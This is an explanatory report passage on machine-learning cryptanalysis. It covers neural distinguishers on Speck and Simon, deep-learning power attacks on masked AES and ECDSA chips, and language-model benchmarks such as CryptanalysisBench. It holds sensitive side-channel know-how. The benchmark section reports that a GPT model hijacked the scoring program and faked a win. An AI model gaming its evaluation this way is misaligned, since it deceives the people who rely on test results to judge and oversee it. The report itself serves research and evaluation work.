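| 5 | 91.1% | 92.9% | 93.0% |
| 6 | 75.8% | 78.8% | 78.8% |
| 7 | 59.1% | 61.6% | 60.3% |

At five rounds the two methods classified 97.6 percent of pairs the same way, which suggests that they use largely the same information. Benamira and colleagues estimate that the version without a network also takes slightly less computation. The methods match less closely at seven rounds, where their distinguisher improves on the full table by only about half as much as the network does.

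*More Insight on Deep Learning-aided Cryptanalysis* (Bao, Lu and colleagues, 2023) gave a more exact account. Anyone with a Speck ciphertext can compute the right-hand word from one round earlier without the key, by XORing the two halves and rotating the result. That word is one of the two numbers added in the last round. Whether a difference passes through an addition in a particular way depends on the numbers being added, so knowing one of them makes some differences more likely, and others less likely, than the table's averages. Bao, Lu and colleagues turned this into explicit rules, which improved the difference table but not the network. This suggests that the network was already using the rules or something equivalent. When they hid this information from a six-round network, its accuracy fell to 75.6 percent, about the same as the table's.

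*Local Constraints Behind Fourier Analysis of Neural Distinguishers for SPECK32/64* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) connects these constraints on the addition with a different line of work, which breaks a trained network down into the combinations of bits that most affect its output.

The network picked up a usable signal that the standard distinguisher left out, and this led specialists to a better conventional test. The signal was a refinement of differential cryptanalysis, not a new type of attack, and they could explain it with known properties of addition. It did not extend to ciphers in general. Simon, Speck's sister cipher, uses AND in place of addition. Gohr, Leander and Neumann found in *An Assessment of Differential-Neural Distinguishers* (2022) that a network can match the purely differential distinguisher on Simon while using only differential features. Benamira and colleagues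 also tried miniature versions of AES. With a 16-bit block and three rounds, the network scored 61.0 percent and a difference table built from the same data scored 62.3 percent. With a 32-bit block, their networks learned nothing significant.

### Twelve to fourteen rounds of Speck

Later neural attacks on Speck32/64 covered more rounds, and so did conventional attacks. The table uses comparisons published by the two Bao teams and by Zhang, Wang and Wang in *Improving Differential-Neural Cryptanalysis* (2024). Exhaustive search takes 2^64 encryptions.

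| Rounds (of 22) | Method | Time | Plaintexts | Success | Keys affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Conventional, 2014 | 2^46 | 2^14 | not given | all |
| 11 | Neural, 2019 | 2^38 | 2^13.6 | 52% | all |
| 12 | Conventional, 2014 | 2^51 | 2^19 | not given | all |
| 12 | Neural, 2019 | 2^43.4 | 2^23.0 | 40% | all |
| 12 | Neural, 2022 | 2^44.9 | 2^22.0 | 86% | all |
| 12 | Neural, 2022 | 2^43.0 | 2^18.6 | 83% | half |
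| 13 | Conventional, 2014 | 2^57 | 2^25 | not given | all |
| 13 | Neural, 2022 | 2^51.1 | 2^29 | 82% | half |
| 13 | Conventional, 2023 | 2^50.2 | 2^31.1 | 63% | all |
| 13 | Neural, 2024 | 2^45.0 | 2^27 | 34% | half |
| 14 | Conventional, 2023 | 2^60.6 | 2^30.3 | 76% | all |
| 14 | Neural, 2024 | 2^60.9 | 2^27 | 34% | half |
| 15 | Conventional, 2023 | 2^62.3 | 2^30.4 | not given | all |

The step from 12 rounds to 13 came from the conventional part of the attack. Bao, Guo and colleagues used an eight-round network, as Gohr's 12-round attack had. They found more kinds of neutral bits, which let them put three conventional rounds in front of the network instead of two. They also noticed that some differential paths work only for half of all keys, a limit that also applies to several earlier conventional attacks.

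A year later, a conventional attack was slightly faster at 13 rounds and worked for every key, although it needed more than half of all possible plaintexts. Zhang and colleagues regained the lead in speed by using a better network and then training a smaller one to imitate it, since running the network takes most of the attack's time. Their attack covers half of the keys. For those keys, after allowing for the different success rates, it is nearly 20 times faster than the conventional attack and uses about a seventeenth of the data. It would take about a day and a half on one processor thread at Gohr's rate of 2^28 encryptions per second.

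Zhang and colleagues extended the attack to 14 rounds by trying every value of one more 16-bit subkey and running the 13-round attack for each. That multiplies the time by 2^16, or about 65,000, so the same thread would need some 260 years. Guessing a subkey can extend almost any attack by a round, as long as the result is still faster than exhaustive search, so the extra round gives no information about what the network learned. The 14-round attack is slightly slower than the best conventional one and succeeds less than half as often, though it needs only about a tenth of the data. Conventional attacks also reach 15 rounds, one more than the attack in the benchmark by Fluri and colleagues, but at that point they are only about three times faster than exhaustive search.

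None of these attacks used a network covering more than eight rounds. Between 2019 and 2024, attacks reached more rounds through conventional techniques and guesswork, while the networks helped reduce the time and data needed.

### Simon and attacks with related keys

Simon32/64 has 32 rounds, and conventional attacks on it are well ahead.

| Rounds (of 32) | Method | Time | Plaintexts | Success |
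|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Conventional | 2^26.5 | 2^29.5 | 62% |
| 16 | Neural, 2022 | 2^44.2 | 2^21 | 49% |
| 16 | Neural, 2024 | 2^34.9 | 2^21 | 59% |
| 17 | Neural, 2024 | 2^45.9 | 2^28 | 9% |
| 19 | Conventional | 2^34 | 2^31.5 | not given |
| 21 | Conventional | 2^55.3 | 2^31 | not given |

At 16 rounds, the better neural attack needs about 350 times less data than the conventional one but takes about 350 times longer, so it would suit an attacker who could collect only a few encryptions. The 17-round attack by Zhang and colleagues was the first to use a neural method, though not the first overall. Its extra round again came from a longer conventional part in front of an 11-round network. A conventional attack covers 19 rounds in far less time if the attacker can obtain about 70 percent of all possible plaintexts, and the longest attack in Fluri and colleagues' collection covers 23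 rounds.

Bao, Guo and colleagues had already found that the Simon networks were slightly worse than difference tables in a fair comparison. An attacker can work out the difference one round before the end of Simon without knowing the key, so a network for ten rounds should be compared with a table for nine.

Bao, Lu and colleagues gave the attacker more power by working in the related-key setting, where the attacker obtains encryptions under two keys that differ in a known way. This can slow the spread of differences through the cipher. They recovered keys for 14 rounds of Speck32/64 with a 76 percent success rate, using 2^16 plaintexts and 2^35.6 operations. The attack works for only 2^42 of the 2^64 keys, or about one in four million. Someone who knew that the key was in this group could try every key in it in 2^42 steps, so the attack is only about 85 times faster than that search. Well-designed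 protocols also avoid using keys with known relations.

### Automated searches across ciphers

Gohr chose the input difference and the network's layout with Speck in mind. Other researchers have automated both choices, which matters more for new or little-studied ciphers than for Speck. Benamira and colleagues had hoped for a tool that could check a design for weaknesses with little human input, because designers propose more ciphers than the available cryptanalysts can study.

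*SoK*, by Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues, surveys the field up to May 2024. It describes a 2023 pipeline by Bellini, Gerault and colleagues that selects input differences automatically and trains the same type of network on every cipher. On eight-round Speck32/64, the pipeline matched the accuracy Gohr had reached with a hand-built procedure.

| Cipher | Rounds covered / total | Accuracy on one pair |
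|---|---|---|
| Speck32/64 | 8 / 22 | 51.4% |
| Speck64/128 | 8 / 27 | 53.7% |
| Speck128/256 | 10 / 34 | 59.3% |
| Simon32/64 | 11 / 32 | 51.8% |
| Simon128/256 | 20 / 72 | 50.7% |
| Present | 9 / 31 | 50.9% |
| KATAN32 | 69 / 254 | 50.5% |

All of these distinguishers cover less than 40 percent of the cipher, and an attacker can usually add only a few rounds when turning one into a key-recovery attack. The conventional record on Present is 29 of 31 rounds. For ASCON, which won NIST's competition for lightweight ciphers, the longest neural distinguisher in the survey covers 4 of the 12 rounds used at the start of encryption, with 50.7 percent accuracy.

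The networks use little data. Gerault (2025), in *Automating Neural Cryptanalysis*, lists this among their advantages, along with their ability to treat a cipher as a black box. For nine rounds of Present, a network with 50.9 percent accuracy would need roughly 3,000 pairs to reveal the bias. The most likely single differential path over nine rounds has a probability of 2^-36, so an analyst relying on that path alone would need tens of billions of pairs. This comparison favors the network, because conventional analysts also combine many paths, although doing so takes them more work.

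### Results from 2025 and 2026

By February 2025, 238 publications had cited Gohr's paper, and Gerault and colleagues counted 71 on neural distinguishers. Progress on Speck has been slow. In *Rethinking Learning-based Symmetric Cryptanalysis* (2025), Yuan, Xu and colleagues transformed the ciphertexts before training and reached nine of the 22 rounds of Speck32/64, which they call the first improvement since 2019. Zhang and colleagues had reported a nine-round network in 2024, but theirs takes several ciphertext pairs at a time, so the two results may not be comparable. Yuan and colleagues also proved that a network-independent learner can find a broad class of conventional distinguishers in less than exponential time.

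In 2025, a team at the Technical University of Darmstadt used a university supercomputer to test five ways of improving on Gohr's method, and none helped much, according to HKHLR's *Exploring Future Directions of Machine Learning-Based Cryptanalysis*. Generating new training data continuously raised accuracy only marginally. Starting with easier examples produced early gains at eight and nine rounds, but these had mostly disappeared by the end of training. Networks that ran the cipher backwards were weaker than Gohr's. Attempts to recognize particular differential paths failed beyond six rounds, and neutral bits chosen with a network's help worked less well than conventional ones. These results show that few obvious improvements remain, though they don't prove that eight or nine rounds is a lasting limit.

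Other work changes the property that the network is trained to detect. *Enhancing Deep Learning-Based Rotational-XOR Attacks* (2025) trains networks on pairs in which one input is a rotated and slightly altered copy of the other. It reports a key recovery on 17 of the 32 rounds of Simeck32/64, a cipher that combines ideas from Simon and Speck. The attack needs related keys, and an earlier neural attack reached 17 rounds without them. *A Quantization-Aware Training Based Lightweight Method for Neural Distinguishers* (2026) aims to reduce the computation needed to run the networks, which could speed up key recovery without extending it to more rounds.

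The most promising recent result used neural networks to help develop an attack that runs without them. In integral cryptanalysis, the attacker encrypts a set of related inputs and XORs the outputs, and with few enough rounds some bits of the result are always zero. *Neural-Inspired Advances in Integral Cryptanalysis* used networks to find such regularities in the cipher Skinny, including some that existing search programs had missed. Zhang, Yao and colleagues then worked out why the regularities hold, expressed them in conventional terms and used them to improve the search programs. For the version of Skinny whose key is as long as its block, this led to a key recovery on 16 rounds, two more than the previous best they cite. The improvement appears to be only over earlier integral attacks, since Fluri and colleagues list a 17-round attack on the 64-bit version, which has 32 rounds in full.

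### Claims to have learned a full cipher

Some publications report much stronger results. Gerault and colleagues discuss a 2022 paper that claimed to distinguish full-strength GIFT-64 (all 28 rounds) from random data with over 90 percent accuracy, and full-strength PRIDE with 100 percent. The paper used a simple network and about a million samples of three ciphertexts each. They reject both claims because the paper lacks the extraordinary evidence that such a result would need.

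Results on fewer rounds give another reason to doubt that a network can recognize 28 rounds of GIFT-64. If one could, anyone with six-round ciphertexts could encrypt them for 22 more rounds, using their own subkeys, and pass the results to that network. So if the subkeys behave roughly as if independent, six rounds must be at least as easy to recognize as 28. Yet the best six-round network in the survey, also using three ciphertexts per sample, reaches only 57.5 percent accuracy. An accuracy that rises with the number of rounds therefore points to a fault in the experiment.

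The survey traces several smaller claims to specific errors. In a paper on a variant of GIFT-128, a network trained on seven rounds of the cipher scored 64.9 percent on its training data and 50.0 percent on new data, so it had memorized examples and learned nothing about the cipher. Another team used only 10,000 samples to train a network to identify which of four input differences had produced each sample. With six rounds, the network scored 92 percent in training and 25 percent in testing, the same as guessing.

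A test can also use too few samples to be conclusive. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2023), in *Quantum Neural Network Based Distinguisher on Speck-32/64*, reported 53 percent accuracy at five rounds on 1,000 samples. Chance alone moves such a score by about 1.6 points up or down, so Gerault and colleagues consider the result probably not significant. Gohr's non-quantum network scores 92.9 percent at five rounds.

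A poor choice of keys can also produce a false result. Suppose an experimenter uses keys made of lower-case letters and trains a network to predict their bits. In the standard ASCII encoding, every lower-case letter starts with the same three bits out of eight. A program that always gives those three correctly and guesses the other five gets 69 percent of the key right without looking at any ciphertext. Compared with a baseline of 50 percent, this would look like a break of the cipher, however many rounds it had.

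Using the same key for training and testing causes a similar problem. Under one key, a cipher is a fixed list of inputs and outputs. For a toy cipher with a 16-bit block, the list has only 65,536 entries, so a network can memorize most of them and then score well on test data that repeats them. The network would be no use against a different key. The security game for block ciphers prevents this by using a new random key each time, and Gohr's training data used a new random key for every pair.

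A random baseline catches many of these mistakes. The experimenter replaces the cipher's output with random data, changes nothing else and retrains the network. If the network still does better than guessing, its accuracy comes from a flaw in the data, such as predictable keys or a difference in how the program prepared the two classes.

Even sound experiments can be hard to compare, because a network that receives many pairs at once has an easier task. For eight rounds of Speck32/64, the survey lists an accuracy of 51.4 percent for a single pair, but 56.4 and 93.9 percent for two networks described as taking 64 ciphertexts, or 32 pairs, per sample. Gerault and colleagues note that no one has yet shown that networks learn anything from several pairs together beyond what they learn from each separately. If that is right, the highest figure is hard to explain. With 32 pairs, Gohr's network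 would give on average less than one extra "real" verdict, while chance alone shifts the count by almost three.

Gerault and colleagues ask researchers to report training, validation and test results separately, give margins of error from several fresh test sets, and publish their code and trained networks. Gohr had already published his code and networks in 2019. The online repository *deep speck* contains the 11-round attack and the trained networks for five to eight rounds, so anyone can generate new keys and check the accuracies.

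## Deep learning on power and timing measurements

Neural distinguishers work on at most nine of Speck's 22 rounds. But a neural network can recover the whole key from a chip that runs all ten rounds of AES-128, sometimes from measurements of a single encryption. It can do this because, besides the plaintext or ciphertext, it receives side-channel data, usually the chip's power use or electromagnetic radiation during the computation.

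### How a chip leaks its key

Transistors draw a burst of current when a bit changes, so a chip's power use depends on the data it is processing. In the Delft University of Technology dissertation *Strive to Fail*, Rezaeezade (2026) explains that designers can weaken this dependence but can't remove it because of manufacturing imperfections.

Using all the rounds of a cipher doesn't protect it from power analysis, because an analyst can measure the first round before later rounds scramble its output. Early in that round, AES combines each key byte with a plaintext byte and looks up the result in a fixed table. The output depends on only one key byte, which has 256 possible values. An analyst who knows the plaintext can predict the output for each value and see which prediction best fits the power measurements. Recovering all 16 bytes this way means testing 4,096 candidates instead of 2^128.

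Post-quantum encryption can leak in the same way. When a chip decrypts with Kyber, it multiplies individual numbers derived from the secret by known numbers from the ciphertext. Rezaeezade describes how this lets an analyst recover the secret one number at a time. The transformers trained on learning with errors had no data that isolated individual numbers, because each sample mixed the whole secret into one sum.

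Timing can also reveal secrets. A password check that stops at the first wrong character takes slightly longer when the first character is right.

A successful attack of this kind shows that a particular program leaks on a particular type of chip. It doesn't show whether anyone could find the key from plaintexts and ciphertexts alone, and it doesn't affect AES on a machine that the attacker can't measure. It may also be weak evidence about machine learning, since Kocher, Jaffe and Jun published differential power analysis, which uses ordinary statistics, in 1999. Results on protected devices are more informative.

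### Training on one device and attacking another

In a direct attack, the analyst has measurements only from the target and may need millions of them. In a profiled attack, the analyst also has a similar device that they control. They run it with known keys and record many traces, each a series of readings from one computation. They then train a model to infer an intermediate value, such as the output of the AES table, from a trace. Finally, they apply the model to traces from the target. Picek, Perin and colleagues note in *SoK: Deep Learning-based Physical Side-channel Analysis* (2023) that this can take far fewer traces from the target, sometimes only one.

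A template attack, the conventional method, assumes that the noise follows a bell curve and requires the analyst to select the informative moments in each trace. A neural network doesn't need this assumption and can learn which moments matter.

### Measuring success

Researchers usually report how many traces an attack needs from the target. That number excludes the training traces, of which there are often hundreds of thousands.

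For each trace, the model assigns a probability to every candidate for a key byte. The tester multiplies each candidate's probabilities across traces to get its score. In the made-up example below, the correct byte is 141, and the 252 candidates not shown always score lower than the four shown.

| Candidate | Trace 1 | Trace 2 | Trace 3 | Score after 1 trace | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
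| 23 | 4.0% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| 90 | 3.0% | 1.5% | 3.0% | 3 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| 141 (correct) | 2.0% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 2 | 8 | 28 |
| 200 | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Rank of 141** | | | | 3 | 2 | 1 |

An attack may succeed on one set of traces by luck, so testers repeat it with different sets and average the rank of the correct byte, which gives the guessing entropy. If the correct byte comes first in eight of ten repetitions and sixth in the other two, the guessing entropy is 2. Blind guessing gives 128.5, and a value of 1 means the correct byte always comes first. The number of traces needed is usually the number at which the guessing entropy reaches 1.

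An attacker can recover the key even when the correct value of each byte is not ranked first. If it is among the top four for each of the 16 bytes, at most 2^32 keys remain, and a machine that tries a billion keys a second can test them all in about four seconds. If it is only among the top 32, up to 2^80 keys remain, and testing them all would take a million such machines 38 years.

### Early studies and the ASCAD datasets

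In their survey, Picek and colleagues date the use of deep learning in this field to 2016, when Maghrebi and colleagues tried convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. Several kinds of network matched or beat template attacks and older machine learning methods. In the six years the survey covers, 183 papers on the subject appeared.

Much of this work tests countermeasures, and the two main kinds are masking and hiding. Masking combines each sensitive value with a fresh random number, so that the chip never handles the value itself. For example, it might store 1011 as the mask 0110 and the masked value 1101, whose XOR is 1011. Each is random on its own, so the attacker has to combine information about both. Rezaeezade notes that the effort grows exponentially with the number of masks. Hiding makes the signal harder to find, for instance by adding noise or inserting random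 delays, which move the informative moment to a different place in each trace.

Cagli and colleagues showed in 2017 that convolutional networks work well despite such delays, called jitter. These networks check for the same pattern at every position, so its location matters less. The team also trained on artificially shifted and distorted copies of real traces, which improved the attack significantly according to Picek and colleagues. Jitter had protected devices partly because conventional methods need well-aligned traces, so the networks weakened a countermeasure that needs relatively few resources. Other researchers still found that aligning traces before training helped.

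Early results were hard to compare because researchers often kept the settings of their networks secret. *Study of Deep Learning Techniques for Side-Channel Analysis* (Prouff, Strullu and colleagues, 2018) addressed this with ASCAD, a public database of measurements from a masked version of AES. The journal version appeared in 2020, with Benadjila as first author, and a harder dataset came out in 2021.

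| Dataset | Traces | Readings per trace | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCAD, fixed key | 60,000 | 100,000 | one mask |
| ASCAD, variable keys | 300,000 | 250,000 | one mask |
| ASCADv2 | 810,000 | 1,000,000 | two masks, and operations in random order |

ASCAD became the standard test, but by 2023 Picek and colleagues considered its first two datasets relatively easy. Perin and colleagues had broken both with a single trace from the target, using networks with at most two hidden layers. Other researchers had found that some bytes in the fixed-key dataset leak in ways that masking should prevent.

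Most academic studies trained and tested on the same physical device, which is unrealistic. Two chips of the same model differ slightly, and a network can learn the peculiarities of one of them. Das and colleagues, among others, took up this problem in 2019 and called an attack on a second device a cross-device attack. Bhasin and colleagues warned that a model can do well on new traces from the training device but much worse on the target. They recommended using three devices, one each for training, validation and the attack.

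### One network for several protected chips

Bursztein, Invernizzi and colleagues at Google tested whether one network design could attack different algorithms and countermeasures without an expert adapting it each time (*Generalized Power Attacks against Crypto Hardware using Long-Range Deep Learning*, 2023). They built a transformer that reads the raw trace, up to 16.8 million readings long. Their main target was ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme based on elliptic curves. They trained on one chip and ran the final test on another of the same family.

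ECDSA uses a new secret number for every signature, and the network had to identify individual bytes of that number. A random guess at a byte is right 0.39 percent of the time. The running time of each of the four implementations did not depend on the secret number, and three of them also used masking.

| Masking | First byte, masks known in training | Last byte, masks known in training | First byte, masks unknown |
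|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Additive | 78.8% | 93.0% | 0.3% |
| Multiplicative | 66.2% | 11.3% | 22.8% |
| Both | 8.6% | 0.4% | not given |

In the middle columns, the tester knew the random masks during training, as a chip's own designers would, but the network never received them in the test. When the tester did not know the masks during training, additive masking defeated the attack completely. Bursztein and colleagues suggest that this was because its mask is longer, at 256 bits compared with 128.

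Bursztein and colleagues recovered the signing key from partial information about the secret numbers. They used a lattice method to compute the key from the network's guesses at the top four bits, which were right 72 to 96 percent of the time in the three masked versions. With about 7,800 traces from the second chip, the attack worked against all three versions, and the longest calculation took about 15 minutes on a desktop computer. According to the team, this was the first demonstration that masks of this length do not stop such an attack. The traces came from a real chip, but the signatures were simulated. The team also chose some of the rules for selecting guesses by trial and error, and does not claim that those rules would transfer to other targets.

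Two earlier network designs, used as baselines, reached accuracies of 91.4 and 100 percent on the unmasked version, but both failed on additive masking.

The experiments also show that a test can easily miss a leak. On additive masking, a network trained to predict only the first byte did no better than guessing, but the same network reached 81.5 percent accuracy when it also had to predict the masks. With both types of masking combined, accuracy began to rise only after 110,000 training traces, so a team that stopped at 100,000 would have missed the leak.

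The network also worked against AES, but the results were less dramatic. On ASCADv2 it needed about 80 traces, while a specialized attack by Masure and Strullu needed 60. Masure and Strullu first reduced each trace to the most informative 1.5 percent of its readings, whereas the general network used all of them. The training and test traces in this comparison came from the same microcontroller.

A masked AES built into hardware was harder to break. In a 2023 competition, entrants had to narrow the key down to fewer than 2^68 candidates on each of two programmable chips. The general network, given as many traces as the best entry had used (290,000 on one chip and 901,000 on the other), found leakage on both but did not reach the target. On the first chip, the guessing entropy stayed between 20 and 50 per byte, which leaves roughly 2^70 to 2^90 keys. A million machines, each trying a billion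 keys a second, would need two weeks to search 2^70 keys and 39,000 years to search 2^90.

### Protected devices in 2025 and 2026

In a 2025 survey, revised in June 2026, Karayalcin, Krcek and Picek report that the best methods can break several targets with a single trace and little manual preparation. That is a large change from the early studies, but it doesn't show that protected products in general are vulnerable to such attacks. Most public datasets come from software with limited countermeasures, and in 2023 Picek and colleagues warned of a widening gap between academic targets and the devices that industry tests. Karayalcin and colleagues also found that published results are difficult to reproduce fully.

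One reason is the choice of hyperparameters, the settings that determine a network's size and training. Rezaeezade explains that settings that work on one device often fail on a similar one, and that a small change or a different random starting point can decide whether the attack succeeds. Bursztein and colleagues partly automated the search. For ASCADv2, it took 29 days of computing time, summed across several graphics cards. They estimate that a rented server with eight cards would finish it in under four days for less than $2,500. They also trained the final network seven times and used the best result for each value they wanted to predict. Collecting the data can take longer than tuning. For the ECDSA implementations, each dataset took from several weeks to months to collect.

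Laboratory tests give the attacker other advantages. The tester has an identical device, can run it with any input, and often gets a signal that marks the start of each operation. A thief with someone else's security key lacks some of these advantages. Such attacks can still work on commercial products. Researchers extracted a key from Google's Titan security key with the help of clustering, a simpler form of machine learning, although Picek and colleagues consider that attack of little practical relevance.

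Generous access makes sense in certification, which aims to find out what a very strong attacker could do. Evaluations under the Common Criteria, an international certification framework, consider how much time and effort a successful attack requires. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security has published requirements for using machine learning in such evaluations. Laboratories work to a fixed budget, so when a network fails, the chip may be secure or the evaluators may have run out of time to tune the network.

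### Language models as assistants

Language models can help with side-channel analysis by writing the analysis code, choosing a method and interpreting the output. There is still little evidence on how well they do this. *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis* (2026), which applies language-model agents to phone software, states that their use for finding side channels has not yet been systematically studied.

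In 2024, Zhou, Wang and colleagues tested ChatGPT on simple power analysis, in which an analyst reads the key from visible patterns in a trace. ChatGPT failed when they used it directly, but it recovered the keys from all 25 traces when their prompts contained expert strategies. Much of the necessary skill therefore came from the people who wrote the prompts.

*Large Language Models in side-channel cryptanalysis* (Waligóra, 2025) connected two OpenAI models to a laboratory board and asked them to attack three common AES libraries and a password check. The models had ready-made functions for measuring the board and running the standard statistical test. The table shows how many examples of using these functions each model needed.

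| Task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-4o (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| AES encryption, all three libraries | none, but with lookup tables supplied | none |
| AES decryption, TinyAES | one, with lookup tables supplied | one |
| AES decryption, mbedTLS and wolfSSL | failed in a single session | several, plus a hint |
| Password check, by timing or power | one | none |

The newer model needed less help on most tasks. Waligóra does not report success rates over repeated attempts or compare the models with a human novice, so it is hard to tell how much they would help someone without expertise. Both models are also much less capable than those of late 2026.

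*SCA-GPT* (Zhou et al., 2025, revised September 2026) describes an agent that carries out standard leakage tests, which are routine certification work, from a single instruction. It draws on 155 expert documents and specialized tools. On 13 real datasets covering six algorithms, it succeeded in 87.7 to 94.6 percent of assessments, depending on which of three language models it used, and took about four minutes on average. A plain agent without the documents and tools succeeded in none. This baseline shows how much they contributed, but not how the agent compares with a human evaluator. Success here means completing an assessment correctly, which is easier than extracting a key from a protected chip.

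*Autonomous LLM-Orchestrated Side-Channel Extraction Against Fully Unrolled and Masked Architectures* (Gurram, Idowu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent attacking a harder target, an AES-128 circuit that computes all its rounds at once, so activity from the other rounds obscures the signal. Standard analysis gave a correlation of only about 0.11 between predicted and measured power, which was not statistically significant. The agent switched to another method and reached more than 0.318 for all 16 bytes, which raised the share of power variation explained by the predictions from about 1 percent to about 10 percent. Because the baseline used a different method, the comparison can't separate the agent's contribution from the method's. The paper reports these correlations but not a recovered key.

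## Benchmarks of language models on codebreaking

The agents that analyzed side channels each worked on a few targets that their developers picked, so their results are hard to compare. A benchmark gives every model the same tasks under the same conditions and counts how many it solves. Until 2026, most benchmark tasks in cryptography were puzzles and exam questions. In July 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich, Anthropic and several other institutions published *CryptanalysisBench*, which tests how well models can attack modern algorithms designed for real use.

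### The tests of 2025

Li, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *CipherBank*, created 2,358 problems by encrypting 262 short texts with each of nine simple ciphers, such as Rot13, which moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet. Each model saw three texts with their encryptions, then had to work out the rule and decrypt a new text without a single wrong character. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest of the 18 models, at 45.1 percent. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 40.6 percent, and GPT-4o scored less than 9 percent. On the Vigenère cipher, which cryptanalysts had broken by the nineteenth century, the best score was 7.3 percent.

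A few lines of code can undo any of these ciphers once the rule is known. The scores therefore mainly measure how reliably a model can apply a rule letter by letter. This is awkward for language models because they process text in chunks of several letters.

Maskey, Zhu and Naseem (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Mismatched-Generalization*, also asked models to decrypt text directly. They encrypted 501 texts with nine methods, including AES and RSA. Without worked examples, Claude 3.5 recovered 98 percent of the texts in a Caesar cipher that shifts letters by three places, 96 percent of those in Morse code and 1 percent of those in the Vigenère cipher. It recovered none of the AES or RSA texts. Maskey and colleagues concluded that models decrypt only schemes common in their training text.

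The score of zero on AES does not measure skill, because even the best cryptanalyst would score zero against full-strength AES with a random key. The zero on RSA is not evidence about real RSA, because the modulus was only 3,233 (61 times 53), and anyone who knew the public key could have decrypted the texts with a pocket calculator.

*AICrypto*, first released by Wang, Liu and colleagues in 2025, covers a wider range of skills. It has 135 multiple-choice questions, 30 proofs and 150 capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles with a planted weakness and a hidden string that proves the solver found it. The best of the 17 models tested matched or beat human experts at recalling concepts, exploiting common weaknesses and writing routine proofs, but did worse on abstract mathematics and problems that take many steps. Because the planted weaknesses are meant to be found, success on these puzzles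 is only weak evidence about ciphers designed to have none.

### How CryptanalysisBench works

Fluri and colleagues built 191 tasks, each on one algorithm. Nearly all the algorithms are losing entries from four NIST competitions.

| Source | Type of algorithm | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| AES competition, 1997–2000 | block ciphers | 15 |
| SHA-3 competition, 2008–2012 | hash functions | 50 |
| Lightweight competition, 2019–2023 | encryption with built-in authentication | 55 |
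| Post-quantum process, since 2016 | public-key encryption and signatures | 63 |
| Elsewhere | mostly well-studied ciphers, such as ChaCha and Speck | 8 |

Nobody planted the weaknesses in these designs, and some went unnoticed for years. But many of the entries dropped out early and received little attention afterwards, so breaking one is much easier than breaking an algorithm that experts have attacked for decades.

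The first tier contains 49 schemes with known practical attacks. The second contains 142 schemes for which the team found no published attack that would finish in the time allowed. Seven of these, including AES and ChaCha, also form a challenge set, where they are set to the number of rounds that the best theoretical attacks reach. A model can pass only by finding a much faster attack.

The model works as an agent on a computer with eight processor cores. It has the algorithm's source code and can write and run programs. A separate, isolated machine generates the keys and answers only the queries that the security game allows. If several games apply, the model may choose among them. It has two hours to write an attack script. The script then has two hours to win against newly generated keys without further help.

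The isolation guards against cheating. In an early version of the benchmark, a GPT model took control of the program that ran the game and set up a fake one that reported a win, and the checking program accepted the result. The isolation also closes off side channels. *CESBench* (2026), a benchmark for the security of cryptographic devices, notes that earlier tests of language models had not covered implementations running on a device, or their leakage and countermeasures.

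### Shrinking the unbroken schemes

Fluri and colleagues added three weakened versions of each scheme to the second tier. With only full-strength schemes, most models would fail nearly everything and their scores would hardly differ. The weakened versions of AES use four, five and six rounds, and those of ChaCha use two, four and six.

Many other schemes have no standard way to weaken them. For these, the team had Claude Opus 4.8 read the specification and propose smaller parameters, aiming for attacks that take 2^30 to 2^40 operations on the easy version, 2^40 to 2^60 on the medium one and 2^60 to 2^80 on the hard one. Eight cores that each do a billion simple operations a second complete about 2^46 in two hours. If a model breaks a hard version, then either it found an attack that takes far fewer operations than expected or the version was weaker than intended.

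A reduced scheme may be weaker than intended, because its parameters depend on one another and a small reduction can make it completely insecure. Checking its strength is hard because that requires knowing the best attack on it. The difficulty levels are also inconsistent across algorithms. The hard level is meant to start at 2^60 operations, but the best published attack on six-round AES takes only about 2^40.

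### Results for five models

The team tested three of Anthropic's Claude models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download. Safeguards on two other models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, blocked the tests. Each model made two attempts at every task, and a task counted as solved if either succeeded.

| Tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
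| Schemes with known breaks | 65.3% | 73.5% | 75.5% | 75.5% | 85.7% |
| Second tier, easy versions | 14.3% | 22.1% | 17.1% | 19.3% | 35.7% |
| Second tier, medium versions | 9.3% | 13.6% | 8.6% | 11.4% | 23.6% |
| Second tier, hard versions | 8.5% | 7.0% | 7.7% | 8.5% | 16.9% |
| Second tier, full strength | 4.4% | 5.9% | 6.7% | 7.4% | 8.9% |

Three of the eight authors work at Anthropic, whose strongest model came first. This affiliation matters little for the scores, which depend on whether a script wins against new keys. It matters more for how the wins were sorted by type, because that depends on how the authors interpreted the models' logs.

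All five models solved the same 24 of the 49 tasks with known breaks. In most of these, the weakness is visible from the source code alone. Some schemes compute an authentication tag that doesn't depend on the length of the message, so two different messages can share a tag. Some hash functions compress their internal state into too few bits. Other designs rely on a supposedly hard problem that ordinary algebra can solve. About 78 percent of each model's successful attacks on tasks with known breaks exploited flaws in the design, and the rest exploited errors in the designers' submitted code.

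Scores rose quickly between generations of models. Among older Claude models, Haiku 4.5 solved none of the 49 tasks and Sonnet 4.5 solved nine, but Sonnet 4.6 solved 34. Sonnet 4.5 often named the right attack but failed to turn it into working code. Later gains were smaller, with Sonnet 5 solving 37 tasks and Mythos 5 solving 42.

### What the wins on unbroken schemes were

Mythos 5 broke at least one version of 61 of the 142 schemes in the second tier. The equivalent totals were 37 for Opus 4.8, 31 for GPT-5.5, 29 for Sonnet 5 and 24 for GLM-5.2. These totals combine very different kinds of success, so Fluri and colleagues sorted the successful breaks into four groups. Together, the five models broke 14 full-strength schemes.

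| Type of weakness | Where it lies | Schemes broken at full strength |
|---|---|---|
| Design flaw | in the algorithm as its designers intended it | SpoC, KINDI |
| Underspecified design | in a rule that the specification leaves out | LIMA, DAGS |
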